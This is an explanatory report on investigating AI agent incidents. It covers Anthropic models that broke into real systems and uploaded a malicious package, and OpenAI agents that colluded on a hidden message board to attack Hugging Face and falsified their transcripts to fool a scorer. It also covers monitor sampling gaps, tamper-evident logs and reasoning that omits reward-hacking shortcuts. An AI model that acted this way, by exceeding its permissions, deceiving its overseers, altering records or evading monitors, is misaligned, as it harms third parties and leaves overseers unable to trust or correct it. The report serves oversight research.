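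Before the incidents, Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the runs had ended. In its much broader July review, Anthropic went through 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three intrusions across six runs, or about one run in 23,500.

To disclose the incidents quickly, Anthropic used what it calls an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look instead of running the same test on every transcript. This search missed the batch containing the January intrusion. After staff found it, Anthropic widened the search about 3,400-fold to include everything from the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, as well as training runs, many evaluations unrelated to hacking, and the logs of helper agents started by other agents.

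The second search began by checking all 481 million transcripts for traces of a connection to the outside world, such as a web address or a public IP address. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million (1.9%) that this check flagged. The search found the four known intrusions again and no others of similar or worse severity.

This was a better design than July's because every transcript went through the same first test, and a scan for addresses probably makes different mistakes than a language model reading the transcripts. Finding the four known cases again is a reasonable check, although Anthropic knew what they looked like when it set up the scan. The scan would miss harm that involves no outside address, such as an agent deleting files on the machine where it works. Anthropic was searching for serious intrusions, so the clean result is little evidence about milder harm, such as the visa applications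 it found later that month.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that almost no other developer could run a search on this scale. It adds that legal duties to report an incident begin only when a company knows about it, so the resources needed to find incidents are a problem for regulators too. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That looks right for the systems Anthropic had before July. It had the transcripts, but until OpenAI's disclosure nobody had thought to check whether Claude had broken into anything.

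Explaining the intrusions took much longer than finding them. On 30 July Anthropic described them as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because Claude seemed to believe its targets were simulated. By September its researchers had questioned the models, rerun them from points in the transcripts and examined their internal activity. They concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness, and that Anthropic should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs from what Claude wrote. Anthropic had based its first explanation on six complete transcripts.

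### A century of reading

OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face attack. The right transcripts were fairly easy to find because the agents began their messages with "zz", which put the messages at the top of the list other agents saw. OpenAI could search its transcripts for the board's address followed by those two letters.

The investigators tested how complete the collection was by trying to trace 100 randomly chosen messages from the board to their senders. They traced 93 to the exact action that had posted them and six to a likely agent, but could not trace the remaining one. The same method showed that an earlier collection of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion, covered only about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack.

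The message board was also manageable in size. The part of the package store the agents had used held about 20 million files and folders, of which 1.2 million had names beginning with "zz". Most of those were fragments of files that agents had split up to send. Reassembled, the fragments made about 6,000 files, alongside about 63,000 ordinary messages. One person spending ten seconds on each message could read all the messages in about a month.

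The agents' messages were hard to follow because they were written in dense private shorthand and often made no sense unless the reader knew what the sender had been doing. The investigators at first thought PHASEONE was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. On their third visit, they learned that it was an agent's name, and that it usually referred to an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to others.

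Nobody could have read the full transcripts in the six days the three investigators had at OpenAI's offices. Models process text in tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word. Many of these transcripts ran to many millions of tokens, though OpenAI redacted the exact lengths. If the average was 3 million, the 1,300 transcripts held about 2.9 billion words, and someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need almost a century to read them. If the average was only 1 million, it would take 33 years. Much of the text is also code and machine output, which people read more slowly than prose.

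The investigators had agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read the transcripts. This used about $400,000 worth of free access, or roughly $300 per transcript. At that price, studying the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed for Anthropic would cost nearly $3 billion, although most of those are probably far shorter. OpenAI eventually let the investigators process 400 million tokens a minute. At that speed, a model could read the investigators' whole collection in about ten minutes, again assuming 3 million tokens per transcript.

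The investigators searched the transcript 12 times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, deleting messages or trying to deceive people. For each stretch of transcript, a model listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the top-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, and wrote reports.

AI had reduced billions of words to those reports, which still came to well over a thousand pages. They were often hard to follow and often did not highlight the most important findings. The three investigators did not have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of the sweeps, which covered joint projects, team structures and the evasion of security checks.

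### What the AI readers got wrong

The investigators caught some of the analysing agents' mistakes. One agent left out a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A sweep for agents that had considered alerting a human produced ten hits, three to six of which were genuine. An early sweep for deception missed that some agents had faked the output of their own commands.

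A subtler error was that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One of the attacking agents had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, labelled to look like routine diagnostics. The analysing agent's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second agent to check, it suggested that the summary might have made the behaviour sound *more* worrying than it was, since the other agents on the board had approved it.

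GPT-5.6 Sol was also reading transcripts of its own behavior. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it, and in those runs it had cooperated extensively with others in activity that it knew was unwanted. The investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them or deliberately misled them, and they thought that reading so many transcripts of agents colluding might encourage it to do the same. They noticed no lies but were not confident that they would have. The mix of members on an NTSB committee guards against this sort of bias. An investigator could get some of that protection by giving the same transcripts to a model from another company.

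These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The size of the message board can be counted, and the investigators could check samples by hand. Their account of why agents joined the attack depends much more on which passages GPT-5.6 Sol selected and how it described them. The investigators say they are less sure of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. They also say the job would have been completely infeasible in the time without AI, and the estimate of a century supports this.

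Hugging Face had more success with a smaller job. Its agents used its log of the attack to rebuild the timeline in hours, which would normally have taken the company days. They also listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The log had about 17,000 events, which is tiny compared with OpenAI's transcripts. The questions were mostly about Hugging Face's own servers, where staff could check the answers, and didn't require knowing what the intruder had been thinking.

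Even so, Hugging Face nearly had no model to do the work. It first sent requests to leading models through commercial services, but safety filters blocked them because they were full of real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a model with freely downloadable weights, on its own machines instead. Wijk and colleagues ran into similar filters at first, but OpenAI could turn the filters off. A small business that rents an agent would have to arrange one of these options before anything went wrong.

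### How regulators handle 154 trillion events

US stock-market regulators collect far more records than the imaginary company's agents produce, so volume alone is not the problem. Their central database, the Consolidated Audit Trail, tracks orders for shares and options as they pass between brokers and exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) reports 154 trillion events for 2024, up from 109 trillion in 2022. Over 252 trading days, that is about 611 billion a day, or some 600 times the agents' output. The cloud-computing bill for 2024 was $135 million, less than a dollar per million events.

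The system is in force but under review. In 2012 the SEC required the exchanges to plan it, and in 2016 it approved their plan, expecting 58 billion records a day and annual running costs of about $56 million. The exchanges declared the system fully in place in July 2024, and their first budget for 2025 was about $249 million. In March 2026 the SEC approved cost cuts. A month later its *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) asked for comments on the whole arrangement. PolicyRisk's *SEC Probes Audit Trails* (2026) gives the comment deadline as 22 June and the 2026 budget as roughly $156 million. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade group, wants the SEC to pay for the system and run it directly, according to its article *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*.

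An order can pass through several firms, and each reports its own part under its own order number. The central system uses these numbers to link the events and gives them a single identifier, normally in final form by the fifth day after the trade. A regulator can then trace the order from start to finish. Before this system, staff had to merge records from different sources, which was slow and prone to error. According to the SEC, records can be linked only if their sources share "key fields", and regulators may be unable to link them accurately if those fields are missing or too coarse.

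An entry in such a database means the same thing wherever it appears. A computer can find everyone who sold a share in the ten minutes before bad news by comparing times, share codes and the word "sell", without knowing what else each seller did that morning. Working out whether a seller had inside information is harder and requires emails and interviews, but by then regulators are looking at only a few traders.

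Investigators have much less to search by in a transcript than in a trading record, where the time is one of the fields. OpenAI's transcripts had approximate times for the start and end of each run but none for individual actions, and OpenAI told the investigators that it could not recover them all in the time available. The investigators estimated the missing times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, for example by asking its computer for the date. When they tested the method on known times, the typical error was about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours.

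More fundamentally, the meaning of an action depends on the text around it. "Send a $240 refund" is correct if the chair has come back and a mistake if the parcel was empty. Searching for suspicious words doesn't solve this problem. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe a hacking evaluation in which models scored surprisingly badly. Some seemed to be refusing parts of the task, so the researchers searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals but missed many others that were worded differently. The researchers' solution is to have a language model read the transcripts and turn free text into countable data, while people check a portion of its work.

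Deployers could also store more of the record as fields from the start. For each outside action, the furniture shop's software could store the time, the run, the tool, the order number, the amount and whether the warehouse had confirmed the return. A search for refunds without a confirmation would then find the empty parcel at once, along with any others like it. Without the right field, records can be hard to search. For 11 months up to April 2026, a setting that stopped Anthropic's safety filters from blocking contractors' chats also stopped the system from recording what the filters would have flagged. The contractors had about 133 million exchanges in that time, and according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, nobody could find the ones that would have been flagged without going back to the raw transcripts.

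Fields work as long as agents use their tools as the designers expected. A refund tool does one thing, but a command line can do almost anything, and a field labelled "command" may contain a whole program. When OpenAI's agents wrote to one another in folder names, a structured database would have accurately recorded tens of thousands of new folders without showing that the agents were communicating. The number of folders might have drawn attention, but a person or a model would have had to read the names to find the messages.

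### What to read and what to keep

Sampling works well for measuring things that happen often. Investigators at OpenAI needed only 100 messages to estimate how complete their transcripts were. If one action in 10,000 were harmful, an audit of 30,000 would very probably find a case. For rarer harm, it helps to choose where to look. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading runs that hit errors, came close to their limits or succeeded suspiciously fast, and oversampling rare but important categories. A small random sample is still worth adding because it may reveal a problem nobody thought to look for.

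Anthropic monitors some kinds of internal agent activity more closely than others, according to the blog rud.is (2026), which summarises the sampling rates in the company's August risk report. One monitor covered all the written reasoning from the most common internal agent set-ups. A second, which was also given the text leading up to each step, checked 25% of the actions that Anthropic classed as impactful from common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic that involved tools, and about 0.02% of the rest. After a further filter, about 50 runs a week reached a human researcher.

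At a sampling rate of 0.2%, a single harmful action has a 1 in 500 chance of being sampled. The true coverage is higher, since the second monitor processed roughly half of the text from agent set-ups at some point, probably because each new request to a model repeats much of the run so far. Anthropic says it has since extended this monitoring to nearly all internal use of agents, but the number of runs that people can read will not grow as easily.

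Tiered retention, which means deciding how long to keep each kind of record, addresses a different problem, the cost of storage. The Consolidated Audit Trail moves certain working files to cheaper storage after 15 days and may delete the industry's test data after three months. Those and related changes were expected to save about $30 million in their first year. The SEC has also had names, addresses and dates of birth removed from the database. When regulators need to identify someone, they now rely on other sources, including an older system for requesting data from brokers. A deployer that keeps a long-term list of its agent's actions could likewise file them under customer numbers and store the names elsewhere.

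None of that makes a transcript easier to understand, and a company may delete records it later needs, because it chooses what to delete according to what it finds suspicious at the time. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely until the intrusions. When it wanted to know whether the habit had grown during training, its researchers could go back to the records of earlier training runs. A company that had kept only flagged runs could not have done this, so there is good reason to keep some ordinary runs in full.

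Any company with this many transcripts will need AI to read them. It can at least measure how well the AI works by mixing known bad runs in with ordinary ones and counting how many get passed on to a person. Anthropic did something close to this when it tested its after-the-fact monitor on its own incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the model's written reasoning, which described everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. In the internal research model's run, by contrast, the monitor flagged nothing when it saw only the actions and results. It caught the intrusion only because the model had recognised what it had done and written it down. A company would have to run the monitor with and without the written reasoning to catch both incidents.

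## Can a log be trusted when the agent can alter it?

Transcripts are worth reading only if they record what the agent did. Airline pilots can't edit a flight recorder's data, but an agent's record is a file, and agents are good at changing files. How much an investigator can rely on the record depends on which program wrote it and who controls that program.

### Four places to write a record

When the furniture shop's agent refunded $240 for an empty parcel, it wrote one record itself, its report to staff that the item was back. The software that runs the agent stored the transcript. The shop might also have had a gateway, a separate program that every tool request must pass through. The payment company has its own ledger.

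| Who writes the record | How the agent could falsify it | Who else could change or delete it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Omit or misstate an action, or edit the file later | The deployer | Whatever the agent doesn't mention |
| The software running the agent | Interfere with results before the software stores them | The deployer, or the company that hosts the software | Entries lost in a crash |
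| A gateway | Break into it, or find a route round it | Whoever runs it, usually the deployer | Work on the agent's own machine, such as deleting a file |
| The outside system | Break into it | The organisation that owns it | Everything except its own part in the transaction |

The agent's own report was false, though nobody had tampered with anything. The payment company's ledger would be the hardest record for the agent to falsify, but it shows only that $240 went to a customer's card. An investigator would need the transcript to learn that the agent had relied on a tracking page, and the transcript is easier to corrupt.

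*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard format for agents' logs that takes account of who writes them. The proposal, by one engineer, is a non-binding Internet-Draft, a working document posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF lists the first version, from March, as an individual's draft outside its publication streams, and such drafts carry a warning to cite them only as "work in progress". The second version, dated 19 August, expires on 19 February 2027.

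The draft lets an agent with little or no verified identity write its own log, but asks the agent to disclose this in the first entry, because it could omit or alter records without outsiders noticing. For other agents, the draft recommends that a gateway or similar component write the entries and sign them with its own digital key. The company running that component may still have a strong incentive to omit entries, even if, as the draft argues, an independent component has none.

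The IETF draft *AGTP-LOG* (2026) has the log's operator sign each entry, so that an agent without the key cannot forge one. In *SCITT AI Agent Execution* (2026), another draft, Emirdag points out that operators can change the logs they control, and proposes that an independent party hold the records.

### False and missing entries at OpenAI

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had a reason to falsify their transcripts, because they believed the program scoring their work would read the transcripts to check that they had solved their tasks in the permitted way. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never implemented that check.

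At least 20% of the agents that investigators studied expressed clear interest in altering their transcripts. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified entries, where the record of an action differs from what happened. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST". All the falsified entries that the investigators found were small tests like this and easy to spot.

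Whenever the agents gave a reason for altering transcripts, the reason was to fool the automated scorer rather than people. They seemed uninterested in changing their written reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. So if the reasoning was truthful, the investigators could learn about the falsification from the same files the agents were falsifying.

They found no plan to deceive staff, which is reassuring, but a false entry can mislead a human investigator as easily as a scoring program. The 7% figure is not a rate to expect from agents in general, because most of these transcripts came from agents that had used the message board, where they shared tools for falsifying entries, and many of these agents were working on impossible tasks.

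Agents had less success with entries that OpenAI had already stored. They could edit log files on their own machines, but several worked out that the real record was elsewhere. One considered deleting its local files anyway: "External scorer likely still sees raw, but perhaps deletion helps." The investigators found no case of an agent rewriting a stored transcript, though they cannot rule it out. OpenAI had apparently kept the stored copy out of reach, as the makers of flight recorders do, but agents could still corrupt information before it was stored. The closest equivalent in aviation would be a pilot who couldn't open the recorder but could rewire the airspeed sensor during the flight.

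The true number of falsified transcripts may be higher than 96. The investigators relied on an AI model to do most of their reading and could have missed a careful forgery, which would not include a giveaway like "SPOOFTEST". They looked for subtle or extensive falsification and found none.

Missing entries were more common than false ones. Most of the transcripts lacked a small amount of the agent's activity, partly because resets of the agents' computing environments had wiped it. An unknown number also appeared to end early. The investigators estimate that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' message-board activity between 7 and 13 July. Some agents wanted a reset to erase parts of their own records. There is no evidence that any had managed this by 13 July, but a deliberate loss could leave much the same gap as an accidental one.

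### A chain of three entries

Engineers usually deal with possible tampering by using a tamper-evident log, which lets people detect later changes even if it cannot prevent them. Most such logs use a hash chain. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of text. The same text always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change gives a different one. With a good method, nobody can in practice write a different text to match a given hash. Sharif's format uses SHA-256, a widely used method whose hashes are 64 characters long.

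To add an entry, the recording software puts the whole previous entry into a standard layout, so that every computer reads exactly the same characters. It then calculates the hash of that text and stores the hash in the new entry. The first entry's hash field is empty because no entry comes before it.

Here are three entries from the furniture shop's run, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

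| Entry | What it records | Hash of the previous entry, stored inside this one | This entry's own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warehouse query: no answer | None | 8c1f |
| 2 | Carrier's page: parcel delivered | 8c1f | 27ab |
| 3 | Refund sent: $240 | 27ab | e05d |

Suppose an employee wants to hide that the warehouse never confirmed the return, and changes entry 1 to "Warehouse query: chair received". The hash of entry 1 is now, say, 51d9. Entry 2 still contains the old hash, 8c1f, so anyone who recalculates the hash of entry 1 will see that the two don't match.

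Entry 3 lacks this protection because no later entry contains its hash, so the employee could change $240 to $24 without breaking the chain. Sharif's format addresses this by adding a closing entry to each run, which also holds a single hash calculated from all the earlier ones.

A more patient employee could repair the chain. After changing entry 1, they would put its new hash, 51d9, into entry 2. That changes the hash of entry 2 to, say, 93c4, which they would put into entry 3, changing its hash to 6b70. A computer can do this for thousands of entries in moments, and all the hashes in the finished chain will match. The same method hides a deletion. If the entries also carry digital signatures, the forger needs the signing key, but a company that runs its own recorder has that key.

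### What an outside witness adds

Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, an article about an open-source logging tool by the programmer Brian Kuan, describes the usual remedy. A witness outside the company's control regularly notes the number of entries in the log and the latest hash. If the witness noted "3 entries, e05d" before the employee tampered with the log, the forgery can be detected because the repaired chain ends in 6b70. Removing entry 2 would also reduce the count. The witness doesn't need to see the entries, so the shop can keep its customers' details private.

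A witness can't detect changes made before it records the log's state, so checking every minute protects the log much better than checking every night. Sharif's first version recommends storing each run's closing hash in a separate system that accepts only additions. The August version adds an optional timestamp from an outside authority. Kuan argues that a witness run by the company itself proves nothing to its customers. He hopes to fund his work by selling a witness service, but the employee's forgery shows why he is right.

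With a witness, a hash chain proves that nobody has changed, reordered or removed an entry since the witness noted the hash, but not that the entry was true when it was stored. If OpenAI had chained its transcripts and had a witness check them every second, all 96 falsified ones could have passed, because the entries were already false when the software stored them. Even an accurate entry can mislead, as it did when the carrier's page showed the parcel as delivered but the parcel was empty.

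A chain also cannot prove that the software recorded every action. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post by the maker of a log-checking tool, suggests numbering each action and marking the end of the record. If a log contains actions 0 and 2, the checker reports that action 1 is missing. This detects entries lost to deletion or a crash. But an action gets a number only if it reaches the recorder, so an agent that bypasses the gateway leaves no gap in the sequence.

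Sharif's August version addresses part of this problem by changing when the software writes to the log. In a high-risk system, the recorder must log the decision to allow an action before the agent sends money, messages someone or changes a database. A second entry records the result, so an authorisation with no result suggests a crash or a deletion. After a crash, the software must also add an entry documenting the gap. Such an entry would have helped people reading OpenAI's transcripts.

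But a shop that followed this rule strictly could not issue refunds while its recorder was down. NovaFabric, Seyedkazemi Ardebili's "black-box recorder", lets the agent continue by default. For refunds and other payments, a short delay seems better than an unrecorded transaction. A shop could reasonably apply the rule less strictly to an agent that only looks things up.

Sharif's format also has a drawback for investigators. To protect privacy, it stores hashes of the agent's inputs, outputs and reasoning instead of the text, so a company that wants the text must keep it separately. A hash can show that a stored text is the original, but nobody can use it to recover a deleted text. A company may also replace an entry with a marker when someone asks it to erase their data, and the checking software accepts the resulting break in the chain. The marker shows that an entry was removed, but an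 outsider would have to rely on the company's explanation of why.

### Gaps that companies make

Companies also leave things out of their own logs, often by mistake. For example, an Anthropic setting kept flagged contractor chats out of the logs until April 2026. According to Anthropic's August risk report, quoted by The Next Web, the setting was meant only for internal use. It switched off filters for dangerous content about biological weapons, and flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blogger's detailed reading of the same document, gives the same cause and says the gap covered roughly 50,000 people.

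The raw conversations survived, so Anthropic could repair much of the damage. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent in that period, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams accounted for 757 of these, and another 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the models' safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the tests chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

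That is fairly good news about the contractors, but not about the logging. When Anthropic published an earlier risk report in February, the gap was still open, and the company had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. Because of the discovery, Anthropic now thinks it is more likely to have similar problems it doesn't know about.

A hash chain would not have revealed the gap, because the entries that the system did write would have matched one another. A witness would have had no reason to suspect that any were missing. A daily test might have worked better, in which someone sends a harmless message through each route into the model, using text that the filters are set to flag, and checks that an entry appears in the log.

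A second lapse described in the risk report involved agents. According to thezvi, an employee whose AI use Anthropic wasn't monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task that included starting other agents on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, those agents ran without monitoring and without asking permission. Anthropic noticed only when the agent, apparently by accident, deleted other people's jobs on the cluster.

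The report also acknowledges that there are simple ways to disable Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring. When the company asked its models to guess the system's most important weaknesses, their answers did not include these. This is mildly reassuring, but a model that intended to exploit a weakness would have had reason to withhold it.

People outside the company can check less. OpenAI attested that the transcripts it gave to Wijk and colleagues were unredacted. The researchers saw no sign otherwise, but they could not collect data from OpenAI's systems themselves. The Office of Rep. Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully explained which period, models and types of evaluation its review of 141,006 runs covered. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell how many runs there should have been.

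### Asking the other party

People falsify records too. A bookkeeper can invent an invoice, and a shop assistant can enter a refund for a customer who never came in and pocket the cash. Auditors have long dealt with this without needing a tamper-proof ledger. They ask the bank, the customers and the suppliers for their own records of the same transactions and check that the figures agree. Kuan told Help Net Security that offering a customer your own logs and asking for trust "breaks the oldest rule in assurance". On this view, an agent that can falsify its transcript is an old problem, and the known solution is to check the transcript against records that others keep.

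This is largely right for actions that reach another organisation. If the agent had sent $2,400 and recorded $240, the payment company's statement would have exposed the difference. OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their separate findings in much the same way in July, and falsifying a transcript at OpenAI did not change the log at Hugging Face.

A counterpart record is a weaker check when the same company holds both records. Wijk and colleagues had a good test for missing transcripts, which was to trace messages on the board back to transcripts. But the board was on OpenAI's package store, where agents had again gained administrator rights by the end of the period. Some agents tried to edit or delete messages, though the investigators saw none succeed. They think it unlikely that anyone materially altered the board, but a bank auditor would still be uneasy about a second set of books that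 the clerks under investigation could administer.

Other organisations have no record of many things an agent does, such as deleting a file on its own machine or reading a customer's data without needing to. They don't have a copy of the agent's written reasoning either.

An outside record may also fail to identify the agent. A bank's customers and staff have their own accounts and logins, but the agents at OpenAI shared a login to the package store and used stolen logins at Hugging Face. In Kuehlewind's draft auditing architecture, several systems would create records as a task passes between them and forward information that helps link the results to the user's original intent. In the shop's case, the agent's software could attach a run number to each refund and the payment company could store it, so an auditor could match the two records without guesswork. An intruder with a stolen password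 would leave the number out, unless the payment company refused requests without one.

Auditors also benefit when the two parties want different things. The roofer wants the full $5,000 from Maria Keller, so he will complain if his bank shows less. If the buyer's agent and the seller's agent run on the same model, they may misread an order in the same way, or cooperate as the agents on the message board did. Matching logs from the two agents would then be weaker evidence than matching records from two banks.

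The most useful check for the furniture shop is also inexpensive. Each evening, someone who doesn't rely on the agent could compare its refunds with the payment company's statement and the warehouse's own list of goods received. The statement would reveal any refund the agent had misstated or left out, and the warehouse list would reveal the empty parcel, which even a tamper-proof transcript would have shown only as "delivered".

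## Does an agent's written reasoning show why it acted?

Just before the furniture shop's agent sent its $240 refund, it wrote, "That counts as arrived, and $240 is under the limit." Even if the transcript is complete and unaltered, this may not be why the agent sent the refund, because a model can write down a reason that had little to do with what it did.

### A gauge, a conversation and an explanation

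An aircraft measures its airspeed from the pressure of air entering a tube on the outside. The tube can ice over and give a wrong reading, but the error doesn't depend on what the pilots want people to believe. Investigators can check for the error by comparing the reading with radar and other instruments.

Cockpit conversation is less direct evidence. In the Miami cargo accident, for example, one pilot's warnings are good evidence that the pilot knew about the speed. Pilots talk mainly to get the aircraft flown, so their remarks usually reflect what they have noticed. But they also keep worries to themselves and can be wrong about their own motives. Investigators therefore interview survivors and compare what the crew said with how they moved the controls.

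A model's written reasoning is more like the cockpit conversation on a flight recorder than the instrument readings, although software stores it next to the actions as if it were another reading. A model produces text in small pieces, choosing each one through a large calculation on everything that came before, including its instructions, the results of its actions and its own reasoning. The reasoning therefore affects what the agent does next. For example, once the agent has written that the parcel arrived, that sentence feeds into the next calculation and makes a refund more likely.

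However, the instructions and results also feed into the calculation directly, and training has shaped the calculation itself. These influences can lead the model to issue a refund even if its written reasoning doesn't mention them. If training had rewarded the shop's model for finishing tasks on weak evidence, it would tend to issue refunds. It could then write the same sentence about the parcel as a model that had weighed the evidence carefully.

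### Anthropic's second diagnosis

Anthropic's first account of its models' break-ins, in July 2026, relied on what the models had written. It treated the incidents mainly as operational failures because Claude kept calling the internet a simulation. By 31 August, Anthropic suspected that the models had interpreted the evidence to suit themselves. In September it identified two faults in the models, biased reasoning (reading evidence in ways that justify carrying on) and recklessness (being willing to pursue the task even when this could do harm).

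Closer reading explains part of the change. Claude Opus 4.7 had written plainly that its target was a real website with real users. It assumed the company was part of the exercise because the company shared the fictional target's name and could be reached from the exercise network. Researchers later paused the recorded run at various points and asked the model whether it had authorisation. It said yes 75% of the time, but when they asked who had granted it, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. A mistaken belief that it was in a simulation could not explain the attack, because the model's main fault was failing to check for permission.

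Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, was harder to diagnose because it did write in its reasoning that everything was simulated. Anthropic showed each result the model had received during the run, on its own, to a fresh copy of Mythos 5. The fresh copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly said that the results were signs of a real system for about 1% of its actions, described them as part of the simulation for 72%, and ignored the question for the rest.

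This comparison is a little unfair to the model because the fresh copies had not read the false instruction that there was no internet access. That instruction would give even a careful reader some reason to doubt what it sees.

When researchers paused the run and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers around the time it settled on the upload. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package at around action 1,400, even though it had by then seen far more evidence that the internet was real.

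The model's answers also depended on their apparent audience. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when researchers described the answer as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it went back to expressing certainty in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange, it had estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When asked why it was continuing, it called that estimate a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

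The strongest evidence came from rerunning the model from just before it committed to the upload, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of these reruns, up from about 11% without the clearer signs, but it went ahead about 45% of the time in both cases. If believing it was in a simulation had allowed the model to attack, weakening that belief should have made attacks rarer. Only an explicit statement that it had reached a live host on the public internet reliably stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

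The internal research model had better grounds for suspicion. It ran tests of whether the internet was real, and some results did look artificial, such as implausibly fast replies. Even so, its reasoning treated 31% of the evidence as pointing to a real system, while a fresh copy of the model put the figure at 66%. When researchers challenged it, it acknowledged at least some bias in every answer.

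One likely contributor to Mythos 5's behaviour was a training decision that no transcript could have revealed. During training, Anthropic tried exercises in which the task was impossible and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. It left them out of the final version, partly because it feared they made the model lazy, and employees found the final version much more usable. Anthropic now calls this decision a mistake. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10 (worst), a version trained with more such exercises averaged about 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic still has not found a single root cause. However candid Mythos 5 was, it could not have reported this decision, because it had no way of knowing that Anthropic had chosen between two versions of it.

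### Looking inside the model

Anthropic also examined the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads and writes. One of its tools, a natural language autoencoder, turns these numbers into English text. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of them (19%) the tool's description suggested that the environment was real. At one point the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page, but according to the tool's description, a real page from the payments company Stripe had loaded.

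A second tool measures how closely activations resemble those that usually come before a given word. It found signs of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control text. The model had not written any such words.

The model doesn't write measurements like these, so in principle they could work more like an airspeed gauge. But engineers understand how an airspeed tube fails much better than they understand how these tools fail. The first tool can invent things, and the second gives only a score for each word. Even an accurate description can be ambiguous. In 103 of 2,430 answers to researchers' questions (4%), the first tool repeatedly gave descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing". That could mean that Mythos 5 was deceiving itself, or the tool may just have been describing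 the text, since in those answers Mythos 5 was arguing that its actions were harmless.

Anthropic calls the internal results inconclusive on their own but gives them some weight because they agree with the results of the questioning. In practice, it still trusts written reasoning and answers to questions most, since researchers have the most experience interpreting them. If the furniture shop rented its model through a commercial service, it could not use the internal tools because it would have no access to the model's activations.

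### What models leave out

Reasoning can also mislead by leaving out the real cause. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer A, and others were improper, such as an answer visible in the test's grading code. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so a full account of the model's reasons would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of those cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%.

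The researchers then trained models in settings that rewarded them for following hints to wrong answers. The models learned to follow the hints more than 99% of the time, but in most settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. These are old models, and multiple-choice questions take little reasoning. An agent on a long task probably has to write down more of its plan to follow it, so it may leave out less than these models did.

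A more recent result shows that training can increase such omissions. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning the reward without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during the run, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer applied to the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

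Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts early in the run and the number later rose by the same 26%, to 1,260. It would have mentioned 888 shortcuts at the start and about 801 at the end. Someone counting only mentions would see a modest improvement, even though unmentioned shortcuts had risen from 112 to about 459.

These rates affect how much an investigator can conclude when an agent's reasoning doesn't mention a shortcut. Suppose she thought there was an even chance that the agent took one before she read the reasoning. If a fraction *s* of shortcuts go unmentioned, and agents that took none never mention one, the chance that it took one is now *s* / (1 + *s*).

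| Rate taken from | Share unmentioned | Chance of a shortcut after finding no mention |
|---|---|---|
| Google's run, at the start | 11.2% | 10% |
| Google's run, at the end | 36.4% | 27% |
| Hint study, R1 | 61% | 38% |
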